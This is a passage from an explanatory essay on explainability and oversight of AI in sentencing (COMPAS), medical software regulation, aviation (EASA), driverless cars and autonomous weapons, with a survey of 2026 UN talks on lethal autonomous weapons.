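These conditions are hard to apply. The scores are not supposed to determine who goes to prison, but if judges use low scores to keep some defendants out, they are more likely to imprison those without low scores. The warnings are meant to make judges careful, but they don't specify how much less to trust a high score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS had been a problem in the case.

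Under the ruling, a defendant gets the judge's reasons instead of the tool's, and a higher court can review the judge's reasons. This protects the defendant only if the judge would have given the same sentence without the score. A judge who reads "high risk" and then finds support for a long sentence in the criminal record may sincerely believe that the record persuaded her, even if the score influenced her decision.

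Checking the facts on the form is also not always enough. The law scholar Rebecca Wexler described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who was refused parole. He found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form but could not show how much it mattered, because the formula was secret.

A court could solve that problem by ordering the owner to show the formula to a defence expert, who would promise to keep it confidential. If COMPAS is as readable as Rudin says, the expert could calculate how much the wrong answer had added to the score. With a neural network, she would also need permission to run it with the corrected answer and see whether the score changed. That would answer Rodríguez's question, but it would not explain why an answer affects the network's score as it does. A state that wants to avoid both problems could publish a short list of rules, such as the one CORELS found.

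### Software a doctor can check

Borrowers and defendants want reasons largely so that they can dispute decisions made against them. A patient with pneumonia and her doctor usually both want a treatment that works. This helps explain why medical regulators first ask for evidence that a product is safe and effective, and often accept that evidence without an explanation of each output.

In 2016 the US Congress made explanation a condition for exempting some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The software must advise a health professional about a patient and let her "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software. It must not analyse medical images or signals from devices such as heart monitors.

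Suppose one program recommends an antibiotic and shows the guideline it followed, the patient's kidney function and the resistant bacteria in her last test. A doctor can check each of these, so the program may qualify for the exemption. A second program uses a neural network to rank ten antibiotics and shows only the ranking. Because a doctor can't check the basis for the ranking, the maker can sell the program only as a device and must usually satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective, a review the first program may avoid.

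The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single recommendation instead of several options counted as a device. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets the other conditions. The statute still requires that doctors be able to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA advises makers to meet this requirement by describing in plain language the program's logic, the data behind it and how well it performed in tests. Some machine-learning software might qualify if it is documented well enough, so the exemption does not exactly separate readable models from opaque ones.

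The exemption makes sense if doctors who can review the basis of a recommendation do so and catch its errors. The experiment with biased X-ray models gives some reason to doubt that they will, since explanations did little to protect clinicians from bad advice. A guideline and a kidney test are much easier to check than a heat map, but a hurried doctor may not check them. A bad rule in the exempt program could then affect patients without any regulator having tested it.

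### Scans, emergency calls and embryos

Software that reads scans cannot use the exemption, however well it explains its output. Tests matter more here than explanations, as in the MASAI trial. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a study in which researchers trained three neural networks to grade dementia from brain scans. Each network classified more than 82 percent of the test scans correctly. When the researchers used LIME to show which parts of the brain had mattered, it highlighted partly different areas for each network.

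The networks may have used different signs of the disease, or LIME may have been wrong about some of them. A doctor looking at one of these maps cannot tell which. She would learn more from knowing how often the network's early diagnoses proved correct.

Accurate predictions alone do not show that a system helps, though. Hildt also describes an opaque system that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted dispatchers when it detected a cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it had recognised more cases than the dispatchers did, and faster. But in a randomised trial with live calls, dispatchers who received the alerts did not identify significantly more cases than those who did not receive them. They seem to have ignored many of the alerts.

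Hildt thinks the lack of explanations could have contributed, but no study has examined why the dispatchers behaved as they did. The system also raised many false alarms, and an ambulance sent to one of those callers is unavailable to others. A dispatcher has no time to read about a neural network, but if the alert displayed the caller's words "he's making a snoring noise", she could ask at once whether the man was breathing normally. A trial could compare alerts with and without such a phrase.

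Fertility clinics use similar image software to choose which embryo to transfer to the womb. Koplin, Johnston and colleagues report in *Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment* (2024) that several products are already on sale and that early evidence suggests they can outperform embryologists, although more research may be needed. The choice matters greatly to many patients, and a single attempt costs $8,000 to $15,000 in the United States.

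Patients would lose little explanation if software ranked their embryos. Embryologists also judge embryos by appearance, and their judgements vary with where they trained and worked. Koplin and colleagues reject the idea that ranking embryos by appearance dehumanises them, since a human expert can do little else. They also point out that if a program were consistently better than embryologists, the embryologists might have a duty to follow it. If they did have that duty, the final human decision would be a formality.

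Patients do have a strong interest in knowing *what* the ranking favours. Koplin and colleagues warn that a program might rank embryos higher if they are of one sex, or if they have a disease trait that happens to go with successful implantation. Many parents would object to such a bias even if it raised their chance of a pregnancy. A clinic could look for it without examining the model's inner workings. If half of all the clinic's embryos were female but 560 of the 1,000 top-ranked ones were female, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

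The harm from a bad ranking also depends on what the clinic does with the low-ranked embryos. The patient mostly loses time and money if the clinic freezes them and tries them later, but if it discards them, she may lose her only chance of a child, and the clinic will never find out that the program was wrong.

### After harm, and when treatment seems futile

Doctors sometimes have to explain what happened even when nobody disputes the evidence for a tool. Under English law's duty of candour, a hospital must tell patients about serious safety incidents, apologise and give them the facts it knows. Ibrahim and Hudson argue that opaque systems can make this impossible. In their invented case, a 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department tired and mildly confused. The triage software rates her low-risk, and hours later she goes into septic shock. She takes beta-blockers, which slow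 the heart, so she never had the fast pulse that the software relied on.

They think the hospital should be able to tell the patient which clinical signs drove the rating, the medical reasoning behind it, and how reliable the software is for patients like her. They would require this of all high-risk tools, accept approximate explanations for moderate-risk ones, and require no explanation from software that predicts missed appointments.

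Their case supports a narrower conclusion, because the vendor in it keeps the software's workings secret, which a hospital can prevent in its contract. If investigators could rerun the software with a faster pulse, they could find out whether the beta-blockers had hidden the danger, even if they couldn't read the model. The legal duty covers the facts that the hospital knows, so the hospital could probably comply by saying that it didn't know why the rating was low. The patient might reasonably find this unsatisfactory, and Ibrahim and Hudson's argument is more persuasive as ethics than as law.

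Disputes about futile treatment are the part of medicine most like a court. An intensive care doctor may conclude that further treatment is pointless while the family wants to continue, and the patient will usually die if treatment stops. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) examine whether AI could help in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*.

The medical records used to train a model that predicts survival may be misleading. Suppose 100 patients have the same brain injury and 10 of them would recover with full treatment. Doctors think the outlook is hopeless and stop treating 80, who all die. Of the other 20, two recover. The records show 98 deaths, so a model trained on them gives the next patient a 2 percent chance of recovery, when the true chance with full treatment is 10 percent. Doctors who trust the model will stop treatment even more often. A readable model would make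 the same error, and a test on old records would confirm the 2 percent. To find the error, someone has to know which patients died after treatment stopped.

Even a correct figure would not settle the dispute. Families may disagree about whether a 2 percent chance is worth weeks of suffering when the alternative is certain death. Prince and colleagues describe any fixed threshold, such as 1 percent or 0.1 percent, as arbitrary, and report that doctors sometimes call a treatment futile when the real reason is that it costs too much. A family that believes nothing can be done cannot argue about money, so it has the same complaint as a borrower given the wrong reason for a refusal.

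If the patient can no longer speak, the decision may depend on what he would have wanted. Relatives predict this wrongly in a third to a half of cases. Some researchers, several of whom co-wrote the paper, have proposed training a model on the patient's own words and records to predict his choice. Nobody could check the prediction afterwards by asking him. His daughter would have good reason to ask which of his words it was based on, since she may know that he was joking when he said them.

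According to Prince and colleagues, doctors in Texas may stop treatment after consulting an ethics committee, while in Canada the final authority lies with an independent board or the person who speaks for the patient. They conclude that AI could help prevent or resolve disputes between doctors and families if hospitals design it carefully and the law regulates its use. One program they suggest would make no predictions. It would list the medical facts, the patient's goals, and the points on which the doctors and the family agree or differ, and both sides could check and correct every line.

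## Aircraft, cars and weapons

A driver may have only seconds to react, whereas a family that disputes a doctor's decision to stop treatment usually has days to ask for reasons. Most adults need about seven seconds to read a 30-word explanation, and in that time a car at 50 km/h travels about 100 metres. In fast machines, transparency therefore matters mainly before use, when regulators decide whether to approve a system, and after an accident, when investigators try to find out what went wrong.

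### Who has authority in the cockpit

In July 2002 two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. Each had a device that detects nearby aircraft and gives the pilots instructions to climb or descend. The Russian airliner's device instructed its crew to climb, but an air traffic controller told them to descend, and they obeyed the controller. The other crew was already descending, as its own device had instructed. The planes collided and 71 people died. The crews had less than a minute to act, so an explanation of the devices' instructions would hardly have helped. They needed a clear rule about which instruction to follow, and aviation authorities have since stated that pilots should follow the device.

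The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also starts by asking who has authority. Its concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue came out in March 2024, has three levels of AI, each with two sublevels.

| Level | What the AI does | Authority of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the person choose what to do | Full |
| 2A | Decides and acts under the person's direction | Full |
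| 2B | Decides and acts under the person's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts alone, and alerts the person if needed | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no supervision | None |

The level depends on what the system is allowed to do, not on how hard it is to understand. A collision-avoidance network would be at level 1B if it advised a pilot to turn left, but at level 3 if it turned the aircraft by itself. The weakness of this approach is that if pilots accept a level 1B system's advice every time, the system makes the decisions in practice, although the pilots have full authority according to the table. EASA partly compensates by also asking for stronger evidence when a failure would be more severe.

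The concept paper separates explanations for people who use a system in flight from explanations for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators. Level 1A needs little beyond the existing rules for cockpit displays. From level 1B up, pilots or controllers should get explanations that are relevant, clear and early enough to use. For example, a system that recommends an airport for an emergency landing could show the flying time, the runway length and the storm over the nearest alternative, all of which a pilot can check. At level 2, the person and the system must also keep each other informed of what they are doing. The 2024 guidance does not cover level 3, where there may be nobody to use an explanation in flight.

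Monitoring and recording apply more widely. The system should check that its inputs are within its operating domain and its outputs within set limits, and users should be told when either falls outside these bounds. The maker must also record enough data to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, including its exchanges with users. After the Überlingen collision, investigators needed to know what the crews heard as well as what the devices calculated.

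Neural networks are harder to approve before use than ordinary flight software. Engineers normally trace each piece of code to a written requirement, but nobody can trace a neural network's weights this way. EASA instead asks for evidence about the training process, an approach it calls learning assurance. Engineers must show that their data cover the conditions in which the network will be used, that they kept test data separate, and that the network works on inputs it has not seen. If a runway-detection network will be used at night and in rain, they need enough pictures of wet runways at night. Learning assurance makes testing more orderly, but it is still difficult to prove that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours.

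EASA has begun to turn this guidance into rules. It published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications that respond to the part of the EU AI Act containing Articles 13 and 14, so the Act's demands for transparency and human oversight will apply to aircraft through aviation law. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* notes that the requirements do not depend on a particular technology. Bailey reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply this general framework to each area of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 meeting of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still called the third issue of its concept paper "proposed".

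### Safety cases for cars

Makers of driverless cars increasingly rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A taxi company might claim that its cars are safe in one city at up to 70 km/h. It would support this with narrower claims: the cars detect people in time, respond correctly, stop safely if a part fails, and send back data that the company can use to find new faults.

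Each claim needs its own evidence. At 70 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a half-second delay needs about 41 metres to stop. Suppose the company shows that its cars detected 2,990 of 3,000 pedestrians from at least 60 metres away. An assessor should still ask about the other ten. If eight of them used wheelchairs, the company has found a group that its cars endanger. The assessor can raise this objection without knowing how the detection network works.

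A safety case can also end up justifying what its writers already believe. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had recently completed a safety case for the fleet, but an official review found that they had missed the danger, partly because people assumed that an aircraft that had flown for years must be safe. Independent assessors of a safety case therefore need the time and access to look for evidence against its claims.

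In 2020, UN vehicle regulators approved Regulation 157, which covers automated systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. If the system asks the driver to take over, it must normally give her at least ten seconds before it starts to bring the car to a stop. The car must also record when the system was on and when it asked her to take over, so investigators can find out whether she or the system was driving. The regulators later drafted a broader regulation for automated driving, with a vote planned for June 2026. The draft combines a safety case with audits of the manufacturer, physical tests and reporting from cars already on the road.

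### The crash record

Driverless taxis now provide outcome data as well. In a 2025 paper in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, compared the crash rates of Waymo's cars with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same areas. The paper covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. The researchers adjusted for where the cars drove and for minor crashes that people don't report to the police. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians.

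The study is strong evidence about injuries, but it has limits. Waymo employees wrote it, though outsiders can check many of the crashes because companies must report them to federal regulators. The human drivers used for comparison include drunk and tired ones, which is right for estimating the effect on public safety but doesn't show that the cars are safer than an alert, careful driver. The cars also drove these miles on several versions of the software and in cities with little snow.

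It also covers too few miles for a reliable comparison of death rates. Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires almost five times as many miles, and at the death rate they used, human drivers would have caused about 0.6 deaths over the distance covered.

A crash record also provides little evidence of how a car will handle rare situations that require an unusual response. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side impact. The car then pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is usually a safe fallback, but here the car should have stayed where it was.

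The car had recorded all of this. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the company had not told regulators about the dragging when they first met. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report in a federal investigation. Recording requirements are therefore of limited use if investigators can get the records only through the manufacturer.

### One network from camera to steering

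Many driverless cars use separate pieces of software to detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path. This division can help investigators even if some parts are opaque. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but alternately classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car. Engineers could correct this without knowing why the network's classification kept changing.

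Another design uses one network to turn sensor data directly into steering. Engineers at Nvidia tested an early version in 2016, with about 250,000 weights and a single front camera. They trained it on recordings of human drivers, adjusting the weights until its steering resembled theirs. The network learned to respond to lane markings even though the engineers had not labeled them. If such a car hit a pedestrian, its log might contain the pictures and the steering commands but no record of whether the network had detected the pedestrian.

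Networks that copy drivers can also learn the wrong cause of a driver's actions. In a 2019 paper, Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine gave the example of a camera that can see a brake light on the dashboard. The light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so a network can use it to predict braking well. When the network drives, however, the light stays off until the network brakes, and the network doesn't brake because the light is off. It would still do very well if tested only on recordings of human drivers.

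Developers can train the network to produce a list of nearby objects along with its steering commands. This may help, but the network could list a pedestrian correctly while steering as if she weren't there, a weakness the list shares with other explanations. Rerunning the network on the recorded pictures with the pedestrian removed is a better check. If the steering stays the same, she probably had no effect on it. Engineers can also use a separate monitor that brakes when radar shows an obstacle too close, as in other forms of runtime assurance.

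Using a single network also changes how a company shows that its car is safe. If pedestrian detection is a separate part, the company can test it on millions of stored pictures in which people have marked the pedestrians. The company has to judge a single network by its driving, and several steering commands may be equally safe. Good results over many miles can still support approval, but engineers will have more trouble telling which other situations those results apply to.

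### Opaque weapons beyond recall

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Andrew Rebera explain that opacity and autonomy together are worse than either alone. They imagine a network that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. If it only advises a guard, he can look at the video, see no weapon and do nothing. They then imagine the same network in a weapon that attacks the targets the network identifies. If the weapon has flown beyond radio range, perhaps nobody can stop it. Its users may not have known that the network could make this mistake, in which case they could not have restricted the mission to avoid it.

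Nobody can call back a landmine, but soldiers know that it will explode under anyone who steps on it, so they can mark or avoid the field. If a weapon cannot be called back and is also opaque, they may not know which people are in danger.

Wood and Rebera still think commanders can use such systems responsibly if they have good practical judgement and know enough about what the systems can do. They argue that no rule book can cover everything relevant to whether a soldier *should* attack someone he is legally allowed to attack. This is a good reason to involve experienced people in the decision to launch. But a commander's judgement at launch cannot correct a mistake she could not have foreseen, which was the difficulty in their own example. Wood also calls military uses the hardest cases for teams of people and AI, partly because soldiers often cannot ask for outside help.

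Autonomy can weaken human control even when engineers understand the software. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an incoming anti-radar missile, and the operators had little time to question it. British investigators found that the criteria for such missiles were too broad, that the jet's identification signal had probably failed, and that the operators' training had encouraged them to trust the system. The investigators could identify the flaw in the criteria because people had written them. If a neural network had classified the jet, they would have had to test it on many similar flight paths to find out why it mistook the jet for a missile.

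### The American directive and the Red Cross position

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, sets policy for autonomous weapons. It calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive neither requires a person to approve each attack nor fixes a level of judgement for every weapon.

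Most of its requirements concern approval and testing. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases from sudden attacks. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and test them again after significant changes. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and have clear procedures for switching the weapon on and off. The weapon should also stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it should end the attack or request further instructions.

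The directive therefore accepts tested performance in place of an explanation of how a system works. It requires tests against an adaptive enemy, which is stricter than the usual testing on stored data, but outsiders seldom see the results. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding international limits on autonomous weapons. Since 2021 it has argued that states should ban those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The laws of war require an attacker to aim at military targets and limit harm to civilians, and a commander cannot do this if she doesn't know what her weapon will attack. The proposed ban concerns a weapon's effects, so thorough testing might be enough to satisfy it even if people can't interpret the weapon's model.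 But the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also supported a clause requiring weapons to operate in a predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable way.

The ICRC would ban all autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not pose a significant risk to civilians and to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. An army may use a civilian bus to move troops in the morning and return it to passengers by noon. An autonomous weapon could recognise the bus correctly that afternoon and still attack it because it missed the change in use.

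### The UN talks in 2026

Countries discuss these rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December from the convention's expert group, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over weapons that identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. States were to limit the types of target, the time, the area and the number of attacks, and ensure that people could deactivate a weapon in time or that it could disable or destroy itself.

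These limits could work without insight into the network. If a drone may attack only twice and must disable itself after 20 minutes, it cannot attack a third time as long as the limits hold. But the same rule would allow 500 drones to make 1,000 attacks, and it would not prevent any of those attacks from hitting a school. The limits reduce the scale of a mistake, but commanders still need evidence that the weapons choose the right targets.

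The wording on transparency changed repeatedly. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that some participants in a January meeting objected that earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. By July the draft required all three, plus explainability. On 3 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that some countries did not accept these as agreed legal terms, but that many others considered them very important. He had kept them with clarifications, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the text the group adopted the next day left the terms out. Human Rights Watch blames Russia, the United States and other countries for weakening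 the text.

A related provision remained in a weaker form. The December draft asked states to ensure, through testing and training, that people understood a weapon's capabilities and likely effects. In den Bosch said in September that understanding was difficult to ensure, so the text would instead ask states to ensure that the weapon "can be understood". A state could satisfy that wording with a good manual, even if the officer who launched the weapon had not read it.

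The adopted text also refers to "control and human judgement". In this order, "human" may describe only the judgement, which could make it easier to argue that software may exercise the control. In a separate reservation recorded in the United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control. Russia wants each country to decide what form control should take, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch nevertheless considers the text a sufficient basis for a treaty, and counts its restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law among its strengths. It regrets the removal of references to design and development. This omission matters especially for opaque weapons, because a commander can decide not to use an unpredictable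 network but cannot make it more predictable on the battlefield.

WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that the number of states in favour of negotiations rose from over 40 to over 70 during the March session. But the convention's review conference, which ended on 21 November, did not agree to negotiate binding rules. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The work will take two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that experts can recommend whether the result should be legally binding. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that armies have already used drones that attack without human direction,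 but only in a few cases.

### Why evidence from roads does not carry over to war

Cars, aircraft and weapons can all injure or kill within seconds, but the evidence available about them differs greatly.

| | Aircraft | Cars | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome data | Few crashes, thorough investigations | Millions of miles, many minor crashes | Few confirmed results, often secret |
| Safe fallback | A pilot or simpler controls, but no stopping in the air | Usually stopping | Not attacking, unless someone is under attack |
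| Setting | Controlled airspace and known routes | Mapped streets, with changing traffic | New places, tactics and equipment |
| Adversary | Occasional, such as signal jamming | Occasional | Always present |

Waymo learns about most crashes because its cars record them. An army that fires into enemy territory often can't visit the site or establish who died, and it may have reasons not to investigate thoroughly. A record with no known wrongful attacks is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

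Changes in the setting can make even an accurate test misleading. Suppose a network can tell military trucks from civilian ones 99 percent of the time. In a test with 1,000 of each, it picks 990 military trucks and 10 civilian ones as targets, so 99 percent of its targets are military. On a road with 200 military trucks and 9,800 civilian ones, it picks 198 military trucks and 98 civilian ones. About a third of its targets are now civilian, although its accuracy hasn't changed.

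The enemy also tries to make the network fail. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre describes a test in which eight Marines tried to reach a robot without its AI detecting them. Engineers had trained the AI on Marines walking around. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. All eight reached the robot. A real enemy could just as easily disguise soldiers as civilians, which would endanger anyone the network later mistook for a disguised soldier. A driverless taxi's recent performance is a reasonable guide to how it will perform next month, because drivers rarely try to confuse it. In war, every successful attack gives the enemy a reason to change tactics, which makes earlier results a less reliable guide.

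Not attacking is a safe fallback when a drone is looking for a parked truck, but when a missile is flying towards a ship, the crew may die if the defences wait. Commanders can justify giving the ship's defences more autonomy because radar can measure the missile's speed and course, few civilian objects move in the same way, and the crew can close the area to other traffic. Those conditions do not exist in a city, where a weapon has to tell a fighter from a man carrying a tripod.

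Incidents are also harder to investigate afterwards. The GGE on LAWS draft would require states to investigate those that may break the laws of war, but a drone that explodes on its target destroys its own records. It could send its pictures and target scores back before impact, as long as the radio link works. But armies want autonomous weapons partly so that they can keep fighting when jamming cuts that link.
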